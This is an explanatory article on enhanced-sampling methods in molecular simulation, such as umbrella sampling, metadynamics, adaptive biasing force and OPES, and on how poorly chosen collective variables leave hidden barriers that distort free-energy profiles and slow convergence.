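# Hidden barriers from poorly chosen collective variables in enhanced sampling

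## What do biased molecular simulations do, and why do they need chosen variables?

Enhanced sampling techniques simulate molecular events that are too rare to appear in an ordinary simulation, such as a protein folding or a drug leaving its target. Many of them add an artificial energy that pushes the molecule away from the shapes it already occupies. This energy acts along a few chosen quantities, called collective variables, such as the distance between two atoms or an angle in the molecule's backbone. The results depend heavily on this choice. If the molecule also has a slow motion that the collective variables do not describe, a hidden barrier can trap the simulation while it appears to be exploring freely.

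### The rare-event problem

Molecular dynamics computes numerically how atoms move. At each step, a program computes the force on every atom from the potential energy U(x), where x is the positions of all the atoms, and then computes where the atoms will be a short time later. Hénin, Lelièvre and colleagues (2022) explain in *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations* that this time step has to be on the order of a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) for the integration to stay stable and accurate. Simulating one microsecond therefore takes about a billion steps.

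At a fixed temperature, a long enough run visits each configuration in proportion to its Boltzmann weight, exp(−U(x)/kT), where kT is the thermal energy, about 0.6 kcal/mol at room temperature and the natural unit for barriers. Averages over such a run equal the system's equilibrium averages. Many runs are far too short for this, because most systems of interest have metastable states, which are regions of configurations that the system rarely leaves. In *Using metadynamics to explore complex free-energy landscapes*, Bussi and Laio (2020) define a system as metastable when its probability distribution has at least two peaks separated by a region where the probability is many orders of magnitude lower. The standard example is the reactants and products of a chemical reaction. A simulation that starts in one peak is likely to stay there until it ends.

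The average waiting time τ for a crossing grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, ΔF:

τ ≈ τ₀ exp(ΔF/kT)

where τ₀ is roughly the time between attempts. Alanine dipeptide, a molecule of 22 atoms on which the field tests most new methods, gives a sense of the numbers. In vacuum it has two stable shapes with a barrier of about 9 kcal/mol between them, which standard dynamics cannot cross at room temperature, according to Barducci, Bussi and Parrinello (2008), in *Well-tempered metadynamics*. Nine kcal/mol is 15 kT, and exp(15) is about 3.3 million. With one attempt per picosecond (an assumed round figure), the molecule would cross about once in three microseconds, or three billion steps. The simulations that Barducci and colleagues ran lasted six nanoseconds, some 500 times less. For a barrier twice as high the wait would be around ten seconds, and no computer can take the ten million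 billion steps that this requires.

### Collective variables and free-energy profiles

A collective variable (CV) is a function s(x) of the atomic coordinates that describes the progress of a slow process. For alanine dipeptide the usual choice is a pair of dihedral angles, φ and ψ, which measure the twist of the backbone around two of its bonds. Every configuration has one value of s, and a great many configurations share each value. Adding up the Boltzmann weights of all configurations with the same s gives the equilibrium probability P(s), and its logarithm gives the free-energy profile:

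F(s) = −kT ln P(s)

The profile F(s) has a valley at each metastable state that s distinguishes and a hill where the system is seldom found. Many authors also call it the "potential of mean force". Because F depends on the logarithm of probability, modest differences in F correspond to large ratios of probability. F differs by about 2.2 kcal/mol between the two minima of alanine dipeptide, so the deeper one is roughly 40 times as probable.

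Trizio, Rizzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advanced simulations with PLUMED* that the free-energy difference between two states hardly depends on the choice of CV, provided that the CV separates the states, but the height of the maximum between them does. Hénin and colleagues warn that a maximum of the free-energy profile may not be a kinetic barrier at all.

### Adding a bias and correcting for it

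A bias potential V(s) is an extra energy that depends on the atoms only through the CV. The program adds it to U(x) and passes the resulting force on to the atoms by the chain rule, which is why s has to be a differentiable function of the coordinates. Under the bias, the system samples s with the probability

P_V(s) ∝ exp(−[F(s) + V(s)]/kT)

If V(s) equals −F(s), the exponent is constant and the valleys and hills vanish. Every value of s becomes equally likely, and the system diffuses along s instead of waiting for a rare fluctuation. All the methods below are meant to achieve this. Bussi and Laio write that with a good CV and an approximation of −F(s), one can regard the metastability problem as solved. The CV must be good because flattening F(s) removes the waiting only if s includes every slow motion of the system, so that the rest of the molecule and its surroundings adjust quickly whenever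 s changes.

A biased simulation samples the wrong distribution on purpose, so its averages need a correction. In principle the correction is exact. The bias has multiplied the probability of each configuration by a factor proportional to exp(−V/kT), and weighting each sample by exp(+V/kT) undoes this. For any quantity O, such as an energy or a distance, the unbiased average is

⟨O⟩ = ⟨O exp(V/kT)⟩_V / ⟨exp(V/kT)⟩_V

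where the subscript V marks an average over the biased run. This is reweighting. A sample taken where the bias was 3 kcal/mol counts about 150 times as much as a sample taken where it was zero. The formula also gives the free-energy profile along any other variable, including one that the bias never acted on, as long as the run has sampled that variable well.

Reweighting works only if the bias is static or changes slowly enough to count as quasi-static. It also loses precision when a few samples carry most of the weight. Trizio and colleagues recommend tracking the effective sample size, 1/Σw², where the weights w sum to one. This measures how many samples effectively contribute to the estimate, and a value that stays around ten means that the biased and original distributions barely overlap. Reweighting also cannot make up for configurations that the simulation never reached.

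The ideal bias is −F(s), but F(s) is what the simulation is supposed to find. The methods differ mainly in how they get around this circularity.

### Five ways to build the bias

Umbrella sampling is the oldest. Torrie and Valleau introduced it in 1977, in *Nonphysical sampling distributions in Monte Carlo free-energy estimation*, with a single simulation and a bias that they built by hand through trial and error. The modern form, which came later, splits the work into many short-range simulations, or windows. Each window i has its own harmonic restraint, in effect a spring that holds s near a chosen centre sᵢ:

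Vᵢ(s) = ½ κ (s − sᵢ)²

The window centres form a row from one state over the barrier to the other, so some windows sit on top of the barrier, where an unbiased run would spend almost no time. Each window yields a histogram Pᵢ(s), and from it a piece of the profile, F(s) = −kT ln Pᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(s) + Cᵢ, with an unknown constant Cᵢ. Where the histograms of two neighbouring windows overlap, both pieces must agree, which fixes the difference between their constants. The weighted histogram analysis method (WHAM) joins all the windows at once. A related method, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), does this without sorting the samples into bins. Springs that are too stiff (large κ) give narrow histograms with gaps between them, and springs that are too weak let the system slide off the barrier into the nearest valley. A variant called umbrella integration doesn't need overlap, because it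 calculates the slope of F from the average pull on each spring and then integrates the slopes. Kempkes and Pérez de Alba Ortíz (2026) automate this variant in *Bayesian Umbrella Quadrature Automates Free-Energy Calculations Across Diverse Molecular Systems and Processes*. They count more than 400 citations a year for umbrella sampling since 2019, so this old method is still widely used.

Metadynamics builds its bias while the simulation runs. Laio and Parrinello (2002), in *Escaping free-energy minima*, proposed to drop a small repulsive Gaussian, at regular intervals, on the point in CV space where the system currently is. After a number of such deposits at the points s₁, s₂ and so on, the bias is their sum:

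V(s) = Σₖ w exp(−(s − sₖ)²/2σ²)

with w the height and σ the width of each Gaussian. The deposits raise the floor of the valley until the system spills over the lowest pass into the next one, which then fills in turn. In a one-dimensional model with three wells, Laio and Parrinello found that the first well was full after about 20 steps, the second after about 80 and the whole landscape after about 320. From then on the negative of the accumulated sum is an estimate of F(s). Their original scheme moved the CVs in coarse jumps, using forces averaged over several constrained copies of the system. Present-day programs add the Gaussians to an ordinary running simulation. Because new Gaussians of full height keep arriving after the wells are full, the bias never settles. It fluctuates around −F(s), and the proper estimate is its average over time.

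Well-tempered metadynamics removes these fluctuations by shrinking the Gaussians. Barducci and colleagues multiply the height of each new one by exp(−V/kΔT), where V is the bias already present at that point and ΔT is a parameter with the units of a temperature. The more bias a place has received, the less it gets, and the rate of growth falls off as one over the simulation time. The final shape follows from a short argument. Late in the run the bias has to grow at the same rate everywhere, since otherwise its shape would still be changing. The rate at a point s is the height of a new Gaussian there times the probability of being there, or exp(−V/kΔT) · exp(−[F + V]/kT). Setting this product to a constant and solving for V gives, apart from an additive constant,

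V(s) = −(1 − 1/γ) F(s), with γ = (T + ΔT)/T

The number γ is the bias factor. The bias leaves a landscape F + V = F/γ, so the system samples s with a probability proportional to P(s)^(1/γ), and every barrier along s is divided by γ. For alanine dipeptide at 300 K, Barducci and colleagues found the smallest error with ΔT near 1200 K, which gives γ = 5. The barrier then falls from 9 kcal/mol to 1.8 kcal/mol, or 3 kT, and the exponential factor in the waiting time drops from 3.3 million to 20. Three runs with ΔT between 600 and 4200 K all reached the reference free-energy difference of 2.2 kcal/mol within a few nanoseconds.

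Dama, Parrinello and Voth gave conditions in 2014 under which well-tempered metadynamics converges. Badanin and Rogacheva (2026), in *On the Convergence of Metadynamics with Gaussian Hills*, prove convergence for a single periodic variable, such as an angle, but show that plain Gaussians fail on a finite interval, where the distribution in their equations ends up concentrated on isolated points. Truncating the Gaussians at the edges, or adding their mirror images there, reduces this edge effect. Badanin and Rogacheva assume that the system equilibrates quickly at each fixed value of the CV. They note that slow motions outside the CV can break this assumption, so their proofs do not guarantee convergence for a badly chosen variable.

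The adaptive biasing force method, which Darve and Pohorille proposed in 2001, works with slopes instead of heights. At each value of s the program collects the instantaneous force f that the atoms exert along s, and averages it. This mean force is minus the slope of the free-energy profile. Once a value of s has enough samples for a reliable average, the program applies the opposite force:

f_bias(s) = −⟨f⟩ₛ = dF/ds

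where ⟨f⟩ₛ is the average over configurations with that value of s. The individual forces still fluctuate, but on average nothing pushes the system back down the slope, and it diffuses along s as if on a flat surface. Integrating the mean force then gives F(s). No windows are necessary. For the passage of molecules through membranes, *Simulating Transport Across the Blood–Brain Barrier Endothelial Membrane* (2026) rates the method's convergence as often equal or superior to that of umbrella sampling, on condition that the simulation captures the motions outside the CV adequately.

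On-the-fly probability enhanced sampling (OPES) is the most recent of the five. Invernizzi and Parrinello (2019), in *Rethinking Metadynamics*, estimate the probability P(s) first and derive the bias from it. At regular intervals, typically every 500 steps, the program places a Gaussian at the current value of s, as in metadynamics, but this Gaussian is a contribution to a smoothed histogram and carries the reweighting factor exp(V/kT). The histogram Pₙ(s) after n deposits is therefore an estimate of the unbiased probability, and it determines the next bias:

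Vₙ(s) = (1 − 1/γ) kT ln(Pₙ(s)/Zₙ + ε)

The simulation continues under this bias, new samples improve the histogram, and the cycle repeats. Zₙ normalises the estimate over the region explored so far, which lets the bias adapt when the system finds a new valley. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite and caps the bias at roughly the barrier height the user enters, which keeps the simulation out of unphysical regions. At convergence, OPES samples the same distribution as well-tempered metadynamics, P(s)^(1/γ), but its bias becomes quasi-static early, so most of the run can be used for reweighting. *A Unified Approach to Enhanced Sampling* (2020) extends OPES to other target distributions, such as one that covers a range of temperatures. *Exploration vs Convergence Speed in Adaptive-bias Enhanced Sampling* (2022) presents a variant, OPES-Explore, that explores faster but is somewhat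 less accurate.

### Why few variables, and why these

Variables have to be chosen because biasing everything that could be slow takes too much computation. Laio and Parrinello estimated that the number of Gaussians needed to fill a well is proportional to (1/δ)ⁿ, where δ is the width of a Gaussian relative to the well and n is the number of CVs. If 20 Gaussians fill a well in one dimension, two dimensions take 400, three take 8,000 and six take 64 million. Wider Gaussians reduce the number needed but blur every feature smaller than themselves. Replacing Gaussians with another shape would not solve the problem, because with too many variables the system never returns to the same combination of values, so there is nothing to average.

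Hénin and colleagues put the practical limit for most methods of this kind at three or four CVs. OPES can handle somewhat more. Invernizzi and Parrinello used it to bias all six backbone angles of alanine tetrapeptide, a slightly longer relative of the dipeptide, and explored the space much more efficiently than with metadynamics. However, *Integrated Alchemical and Conformational Enhanced Sampling for Solvation Free Energy Calculations* (2026) identifies the number of dimensions as a limit on OPES as well. Other schemes spread many CVs over several coupled simulations. Kempkes and Pérez de Alba Ortíz describe one or two CVs as by far the most common setting in practice, even for larger systems such as small proteins.

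A researcher has to compress the slow behaviour of thousands of atoms into one or two collective variables (CVs). For a transition between two states A and B, the ideal variable in theory is the committor, the probability that a trajectory starting from a given configuration reaches B before A. It is close to zero in A, close to one in B and about one half at the transition state. But measuring it directly takes many trajectories from the region between the states, and a researcher who could already sample that region would hardly need the bias. Hénin and colleagues call the search for CVs that approximate the committor very challenging and rarely done in practice, although newer methods show promise. Researchers usually rely on chemical and physical intuition instead, choosing variables such as the distance between a drug and its binding site or an angle that visibly differs between two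 known structures. Such a variable may separate the end states perfectly and still describe the transition between them poorly. Invernizzi and Parrinello regard this as normal, and remark that even a good CV for a complex system is usually suboptimal, meaning it leaves out at least one slow motion.

In the first metadynamics paper, Laio and Parrinello studied a sodium and a chloride ion separating in water. The natural variable is the distance between the ions, but they added two more, the electric fields that nearby water molecules produce at each ion. They found that the transition region lay at an angle to the axes of these variables. Neither the distance nor the fields alone could fully describe the event, because the water has to rearrange as the ions part. They also studied alanine dipeptide in water using only its two backbone angles, although earlier work had shown that the water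 takes part in that transition too. Omitting the water did no harm here, and the free-energy profile along ψ, one of the two angles, came within 0.2 kcal/mol of an independent calculation. Their explanation was that the neglected motions had only small barriers, so even short runs sampled them thoroughly at each value of the angles.

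## How can a barrier stay hidden from the chosen variable?

Leaving a slow motion out of the variables can do far more harm than leaving out the fast-moving water around alanine dipeptide. A bias along s, however strong, does not lower any barrier that the molecule has to cross while s stays the same, because the bias depends only on s. This applies to all five methods described above.

### What the bias leaves unchanged

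Under a static bias V(s), the simulation samples a configuration x with the probability

p_V(x) ∝ exp(−[U(x) + V(s(x))]/kT)

Consider only the configurations that share one value of the CV, for example all those in which two particular atoms are five ångströms apart. V(s) is the same number for every one of them, so the bias multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, exp(−V(s)/kT). Dividing by the total over these configurations gives their conditional distribution:

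p_V(x | s) = exp(−U(x)/kT) exp(−V(s)/kT) / ∫ₛ exp(−U(x′)/kT) exp(−V(s)/kT) dx′

where the integral runs over all configurations x′ with that value of s. The bias factor stands both above and below the line and cancels:

p_V(x | s) = exp(−U(x)/kT) / ∫ₛ exp(−U(x′)/kT) dx′ = p(x | s)

The probability of a configuration x is the product P(s) · p(x | s). The bias changes only P(s) and leaves the conditional distribution p(x | s) unchanged.

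The bias V(s) adds the same energy to any two configurations with the same s, so the energy difference between them does not change. A path between them at constant s therefore keeps its full barrier. The force from the bias acts along the gradient of s, perpendicular to the surfaces of constant s, so it never pushes the molecule along such a path. An adaptive method changes V(s) as it runs, but at each moment the bias still depends only on s, so the same argument applies.

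Lelièvre, Lin and Monmarché (2025), in *Convergence rates for an Adaptive Biasing Potential scheme*, note that the biased and unbiased distributions are identical when conditioned on the collective variables. They compare a bias of −F(s) to an infinite temperature that applies only to the collective variables. Well-tempered metadynamics corresponds to a finite temperature, T + ΔT. With the settings that worked best for alanine dipeptide, the backbone angles behave as if at 1500 K while the rest of the molecule remains at 300 K.

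An orthogonal degree of freedom, written y here, is one that can change while s stays fixed. A barrier along y is a hidden barrier. It does not appear in the profile F(s), which is computed from the total probability of all values of y at each s. The bias does not lower it either, for the reason just given. In *Enhanced sampling in molecular dynamics using metadynamics, replica-exchange, and temperature-acceleration*, Abrams and Bussi (2014) define enhanced sampling of this kind as surmounting the free-energy barriers "in a chosen CV space", which the investigator has to supply.

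*A two-scale approach for sampling local free energy minimisers* (2026) notes that biasing works well when y has no large barriers, because the conditional distributions are then easy to sample. Lelièvre, Lin and Monmarché add that these distributions should each have a single, narrow peak, so that knowing s is almost enough to reconstruct the whole configuration. However, in *Long-time convergence of an Adaptive Biasing Force method*, Lelièvre and Minoukadeh (2010) treat conditional distributions with several peaks, at least at some values of s, as the generic case in practice. They explain that a suitable variable is hard to find for a high-dimensional system, and that one or two variables may be too few to describe all the slow motions.

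### How long the hidden barrier holds

Suppose that a molecule has two slow motions, s and y, with two stable states along each. The barrier along s is 10 kT. The barrier along y is 15 kT at every value of s, and the molecule attempts each crossing once per picosecond. The average waits are then

τₛ ≈ exp(10) ps ≈ 22 ns

τ_y ≈ exp(15) ps ≈ 3.3 µs

An ordinary 100 ns run would cross the barrier along s four or five times but probably never cross the one along y.

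Now a researcher biases s, and the bias flattens F(s) completely. If the molecule needs 100 ps to diffuse from one end of s to the other (an assumed figure), the same 100 ns contain about a thousand passages. The 22 ns wait has gone. The 3.3 µs wait has not changed at all. Crossings of a high barrier occur at random with a constant rate, so the probability of at least one crossing within a time t is

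1 − exp(−t/τ_y) = 1 − exp(−100/3270) ≈ 3%

The run would have to be almost 10 µs long, about a hundred times its actual length, to have a 95% chance of reaching the other y state. Repeating the run doesn't help much either. If ten independent runs start in the same y state, the chance that all ten miss the other one is about 74%, and in that case their results will agree very well.

If the researcher could bias only one variable, y would have been the better choice. The remaining wait would then have been the 22 ns along s, which a 100 ns run is barely long enough to sample. For this reason, *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) requires collective variables to capture the slowest motions of the system. But the motion a researcher wants to study, such as a drug leaving its binding site, may not be the slowest one that affects the result.

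### What a trapped run reports

The effect on the free energy depends on how s and y are coupled. Call the two states along s A and B, and the two states along y 0 and 1. Each y state has its own profile, F₀(s) or F₁(s), which is the profile of a molecule that never leaves that state. Suppose the values are as follows, in units of kT:

| | at A | at B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 only | 0 | 4 | 4 |
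| y = 1 only | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| both, at equilibrium | −0.002 | 0.951 | 0.95 |

The last row follows from adding the probabilities of the two y states:

F(s) = −kT ln[exp(−F₀(s)/kT) + exp(−F₁(s)/kT)]

At B, for example, this is −ln(exp(−4) + exp(−1)) = 0.951. The true difference between A and B is therefore 0.95 kT, and A is 2.6 times as probable as B.

A run that stays in y = 0 gives a free-energy difference of 4 kT, which makes A 55 times as probable as B. A run that stays in y = 1 gives −5 kT, which makes B about 150 times as probable as A. At room temperature these differences are roughly 2.4 and −3.0 kcal/mol, while the correct value is 0.6. The errors are large because at equilibrium the molecule changes y on its way from A to B. At A, 99.8% of the molecules are in state 0, and at B 95% are in state 1. A run trapped in state 0 therefore estimates the free energy of B from only the remaining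 5% of the molecules there.

The error can't be detected from the profile, because the trapped run converges correctly to F₀(s). Its histogram along s becomes flat, its bias settles, and more simulation time narrows the error bar around 4 kT. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) notes that reducing a problem to a few variables makes it difficult to judge whether the sampling has missed hidden barriers, particularly in complex materials.

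Reweighting cannot correct the result. The weight exp(V/kT) depends only on s, so configurations with y = 0 and y = 1 receive the same weight if they have the same s. The reweighted average therefore keeps whatever proportion of the two states the run collected at each s.

The adaptive biasing force method shows the same error from the side of the forces. Lelièvre, Otto and colleagues (2007), in *Long-time convergence of an Adaptive Biasing Force method*, write the slope of F(s) as an average of the local force over the conditional distribution. With two y states this becomes

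dF/ds = p(0 | s) dF₀/ds + p(1 | s) dF₁/ds

where p(0 | s) and p(1 | s) are the equilibrium shares of the two states at that s. A trapped run has only one of the two terms, with a weight of one. A run that crosses the hidden barrier once, halfway through, is hardly better off. If it ends up with equal numbers of samples from both states at every s, both weights are one half, and the calculated difference is (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5 kT. The run has now visited everything there is to visit, and it still puts B below A.

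Crossing the hidden barrier also produces detectable symptoms. Before the crossing, the bias flattens F₀(s). In state 1, the molecule moves on F₁(s) − F₀(s), which is 6 kT at A and −3 kT at B. The old bias therefore holds it at B, 9 kT below A, until enough new samples correct the bias. Hénin and colleagues describe these symptoms for the adaptive biasing force method, in which slow orthogonal motions make the estimated slopes drift and the trajectory gets stuck in one region of the CV for a long time. A run that never crosses the hidden barrier may show neither symptom.

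### When the profile is right anyway

A hidden barrier does not always spoil F(s). Suppose that the energy separates into a part that depends only on s and a part that depends only on y:

U = u(s) + w(y)

Then the probability of s is

P(s) ∝ exp(−u(s)/kT) ∫ exp(−w(y)/kT) dy

The integral over y is the same for every s, so F(s) = u(s) plus a constant. Restricting the integral to a single y state changes only the constant. The same conclusion follows from the forces. When the CV is one of the coordinates, as in the model that Lelièvre and Minoukadeh analyse, the local force being averaged is the derivative of the energy with respect to that coordinate. Here that derivative is u′(s), which is the same in every y state, so the average is the same whichever state the run is trapped in.

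In the table above, this would happen if state 1 had a free energy of 10 kT at B instead of 1 kT. The free-energy difference between A and B would then be 4 kT in each y state and in the two combined. The run would still give wrong results for anything that depends on y, such as the populations of the two y states, the average of a distance that changes with y, or a free-energy profile along y obtained by reweighting.

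A run trapped in one y state still gives the correct difference between A and B if the gap F₁(s) − F₀(s) is the same at both, even without exact separation. If the gap changes, the error is at most the size of that change, because the true difference always lies between the differences for the individual y states. In the example, the gap changes by 9 kT, from 6 to −3, and the true difference of 0.95 kT lies between −5 and 4. A hidden state that is improbable at every s also causes little error, provided the run doesn't start in it. If state 1 had a free energy of 9 kT at B, the true difference would be 3.996 kT, and a run trapped in state 0 would be off by less than 0.01 kT.

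A slow motion that matters to a transition is usually coupled to it. For example, the motion of the surrounding water is coupled to the separation of sodium and chloride ions. If this water were also slow to rearrange, biasing only the distance between the ions would give the wrong free-energy profile.

### Two states with the same value of the variable

The hidden barrier is hardest to overcome when it separates two stable states that have nearly the same s. The profile then shows both states as a single valley. The bias fills that valley and pushes the molecule out of it, but no direction along s leads from one of the merged states to the other.

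Zhang and Chen (2018), in *Unfolding Hidden Barriers by Active Enhanced Sampling*, call this "orthogonal space degeneracy" and demonstrate it on alanine dipeptide in the gas phase. They compared two pairs of variables in well-tempered metadynamics runs of 100 ns each. One pair was the backbone angles φ and ψ. The other was the radius of gyration, which measures how compact a molecule is, and the number of hydrogen bonds within the molecule. Researchers commonly use the second pair to map the shapes of biomolecules, and it seems a natural way to follow a chain as it folds.

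The free-energy landscape had three major basins (C7eq, C5 and C7ax) as a function of φ and ψ, but only two minima as a function of the radius of gyration and the hydrogen-bond count. C7ax merged with C7eq because the two are about equally compact and have similar numbers of hydrogen bonds, although they differ clearly in φ.

Zhang and Chen then measured how fast the molecule leaves C7ax. They defined a region A as all configurations with φ between 17.2° and 126.1°, and calculated

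C(t) = ⟨1_A(x(0)) 1_A(x(t))⟩ / ⟨1_A(x(0))²⟩

where 1_A(x) is one if the configuration lies in A and zero otherwise. C(t) is thus the probability that a molecule found in C7ax is in C7ax again a time t later. It starts at one, and it falls quickly if the molecule escapes quickly. They used only samples from after the first 50 ns, when the bias had largely converged, so that a bias still under construction would not distort the comparison.

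C(t) fell fast under the bias on φ and ψ but very slowly under the bias on the other two variables. Although the second bias had converged, it did not speed up the exchange between C7ax and the other basins. The invariance of the conditional distribution predicts this. Zhang and Chen also reweighted the samples, mapped them back onto φ and ψ, and measured how far the resulting free energies were from a benchmark landscape. The run with the poor variables converged far less well than the equally long run with the good ones.

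The comparison is unusually clean because only the variables differed, not the molecule or the biasing method. But it depended on knowing beforehand that φ mattered, since both the definition of region A and the benchmark use φ. Someone who had only the radius of gyration and the hydrogen-bond count would have seen a tidy landscape with two minima.

Zhang and Chen found similar behaviour in met-enkephalin, a peptide of five amino acids, where the right variables are less obvious. They ran metadynamics for 1 µs on the radius of gyration, the hydrogen-bond count and the deviation of the backbone from a reference structure. To measure progress, they counted the distinct shapes the run had reached, discarding any whose ten backbone angles were too close to those of another. After about 200 ns the rate of discovery fell, and the simulation spent most of its remaining time on stable shapes it had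 already visited. The rate did not fall in this way when they replaced the fixed variables with ones relearned by a neural network during the simulation.

Even the learned variables merged some states at first. One minimum on the early landscape contained two groups of met-enkephalin structures. The radius of gyration separated them, although it had hidden a state in the dipeptide. Whether a variable hides a state therefore depends on the molecule and on the other variables used with it.

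### The right states and the wrong transition state

A barrier can also stay hidden between states that the variable separates well. Trizio and colleagues illustrate this by comparing three collective variables in a two-dimensional toy model. The coordinate x did not fully separate the stable states. The coordinate y separated them but did not clearly distinguish the transition state from them. A nonlinear function of x and y separated the stable states from each other and from the transition state.

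The consequences are easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that the real transition state lies 15 kT above state A, at s = 0.5. Suppose also that the valley of A is wide or curved, so that some ordinary configurations of A have s = 0.5 as well, and that these have a free energy of 6 kT between them. The profile adds up both groups:

F(0.5) = −kT ln[exp(−6) + exp(−15)] ≈ 6 kT

The ordinary configurations are so much more probable than the transition state that they hide it. Including more configurations at the same s can only raise the probability there, which lowers the free-energy maximum. A researcher who mistook the 6 kT for the real barrier would predict a crossing every 0.4 ns, but the true wait without a bias is 3.3 µs.

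A bias that flattens this profile brings the molecule to s = 0.5 repeatedly, but most of these visits end back in A because only one in about 8,100 of the configurations there belongs to the transition state. A hidden barrier of 9 kT remains, with a wait of about 8 ns. This wait is 400 times shorter than the unbiased one, and a 100 ns run would cross a dozen times. Given enough crossings, even a suboptimal variable like this one gives the correct free-energy difference between A and B. The observed mechanism is less reliable. *Data-driven path collective variables* (2023) lists it among the results that depend on the choice of CV, and researchers often interpret a transition with the same variables they used to drive it.

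### Parallel channels

In the third situation, a barrier separates two routes instead of two end states. Two valleys run side by side along s, with a high ridge between them. At any s in the middle, the conditional distribution has two peaks, and the molecule can't get from one to the other. But the valleys may join at one or both ends, where the molecule can switch between them easily.

Here a bias along s can help with a barrier that it does not lower. Suppose the ridge is 15 kT high over most of the range of s, but only 5 kT high in a region that covers a tenth of it. If the bias makes the distribution along s flat, the molecule spends a tenth of its time in that region, where it would cross once every exp(5) ps ≈ 150 ps, so it changes valley every 1.5 ns on average. If the region has a free energy of 10 kT, the molecule would spend only 1/22,000 of its time there without the bias, and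 crossing by this route would take 3.3 µs on average. The bias does not change the conditional distribution at each s, only how often the molecule visits the values of s where crossing is easy.

Lelièvre and Minoukadeh studied a mathematical model of this situation for the adaptive biasing force method. They found that the ridge need not limit convergence if the molecule can change channels at some values of s and the overall free energy is a good bias within each channel. The example in the table illustrates the second condition. Even the perfect bias, −F(s), flattens only the combined free energy of the two y states. It leaves A about 6 kT above B within state 1, and B about 3 kT above A within state 0. If the molecule could change y only near A, it would have to climb 6 kT to leave state 1, which would make the wait about 400 times longer.

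Lelièvre and Minoukadeh were motivated by simulations of deca-alanine, a chain of ten alanine units, that used the distance between the chain's ends as the CV. As the chain shortens, it can buckle along several channels, each leading to a different compact shape. The simulations used many copies of the molecule that shared one bias. Once a copy had entered a channel, it almost never switched to another, but different copies entered different channels, and the combined results were reliable. The compact shapes belong to different stable states, so the channels meet at only one end. Lelièvre and Minoukadeh consider this less favourable for fast convergence than channels that meet at both ends.

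Umbrella sampling with narrow windows loses this advantage. In slides for a 2018 workshop, *Sampling the free energy surfaces of collective variables*, Hénin drew a landscape with two channels separated by a hidden barrier, divided it into windows, and headed the next slide "Umbrella Sampling or Not Sampling?". A window in the middle of the range keeps s where the ridge is high, so the molecule cannot reach the end where the channels meet. It stays in its starting channel until it crosses the ridge, and the wait for that is again 3.3 µs in every such window.

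The windows can then fit together perfectly and still give a wrong profile. Suppose, with the numbers from the table, that the windows on A's side all started in state 0 and those on B's side in state 1, and that each profile changes linearly along s. The combined profile rises by 2 kT from A to the midpoint and falls by 2.5 kT from there to B, a total change of −0.5 kT instead of 0.95 kT. Where the two groups of windows meet, their histograms overlap well along s, even though the configurations behind them belong to different channels.

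## How much does a hidden barrier slow convergence?

The waiting times in the previous section came from a simplified model in which a molecule jumps between two hidden states at a constant rate. Mathematicians have studied convergence more generally, for any number of hidden states and for a bias that is still changing. Lelièvre, Otto and colleagues proved the central result, that the adaptive biasing force method converges exponentially, but slow hidden motions can make the guaranteed rate extremely small.

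### Two errors that shrink at different speeds

The proof concerns an idealised version of the method in which infinitely many copies of the molecule run at once and share one bias. At every moment, this bias cancels the exact average force at each value of s. The atoms follow overdamped dynamics, in which friction is so strong that inertia is negligible. In the simplest case, s is an angle, scaled so that a full turn has length one. The formulas below use units in which kT and the diffusion coefficient also equal one.

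To measure how far the copies are from equilibrium, Lelièvre, Otto and colleagues use the relative entropy of two probability distributions p and q:

H(p|q) = ∫ p ln(p/q) dx

It is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The relative entropy E between the current distribution of the copies and the final one is the sum of two parts:

E = E_M + E_m

The macroscopic part, E_M, compares only the distributions of s. The microscopic part, E_m, compares the conditional distributions at each s and averages the result over s.

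If a run of the system tabulated in the previous section never leaves state 0 but has a flat histogram along s, its E_M is zero. The equilibrium share of state 0 at each s is p(0|s), so the relative entropy of the run's conditional distribution is −ln p(0|s), which is 0.0025 at A and 3.05 at B. These values are also the errors of the trapped profile in kT, because −ln p(0|s) equals [F₀(s) − F(s)]/kT. The whole error is in E_m, and the flat histogram is evidence only that E_M is small.

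E_M shrinks quickly for any molecule. At each s, the bias cancels the average force on the copies that are there at that moment. This is true from the start, even while the bias is still a poor estimate of dF/ds. The density of copies along s, ψ(s, t), therefore spreads as if there were no forces at all:

∂ψ/∂t = ∂²ψ/∂s²

On a circle of length one, the slowest mode of ψ decays as exp(−rt) with r = 4π² ≈ 39. This rate does not depend on the barriers in F(s).

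The other part, E_m, obeys an inequality:

d√E_m/dt ≤ −ρ √E_m + M √(I₀/2ρ) exp(−rt)

Here ρ is the logarithmic Sobolev constant of the conditional distributions, which measures how fast they equilibrate. M is the largest value of |∂²U/∂s∂y|, the coupling between s and the hidden motions, and I₀ measures how uneven the distribution of s was at the start. The term with ρ describes the relaxation at fixed s. The term with M describes a disturbance, which lasts only as long as the copies are still spreading along s. Solving the inequality gives

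√E_m ≤ C exp(−λt), with λ = min(ρ, r)

where C is a constant. The slower of the two processes sets the guaranteed rate, and in practice this is nearly always the relaxation at fixed s.

Lelièvre, Otto and colleagues also bound the error of the bias. The squared error in the slope of F, averaged over s, is at most (2M²/ρ) E_m. If the energy separates into a part for s and a part for y, as in the harmless case from the previous section, M is zero and the slope is correct from the start, however high the hidden barrier. A weak coupling makes M small, which lowers the bound.

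### The logarithmic Sobolev constant

For a distribution q, the constant ρ is the largest number for which

H(p|q) ≤ (1/2ρ) ∫ p |∇ ln(p/q)|² dx

holds for every distribution p. The integral on the right, the Fisher information, is the speed at which H falls when copies distributed as p diffuse in the energy landscape of q. The inequality therefore sets a minimum speed for any given distance from equilibrium. Lelièvre, Lin and Monmarché note that it is equivalent to exponential decay from every starting distribution:

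H(t) ≤ H(0) exp(−2ρt)

So ρ is the rate at which a system is guaranteed to forget where it started, even from the worst possible start.

For a single harmonic well, ½αy², the constant is α, so a stiffer spring relaxes faster. Lelièvre and Minoukadeh give the example of a double well, W(y) = y⁴/4 − y²/2, which has minima at y = −1 and y = 1 and a barrier at y = 0. Its constant scales as exp(−ΔW/kT), where ΔW is the barrier height, so it falls exponentially as the barrier rises.

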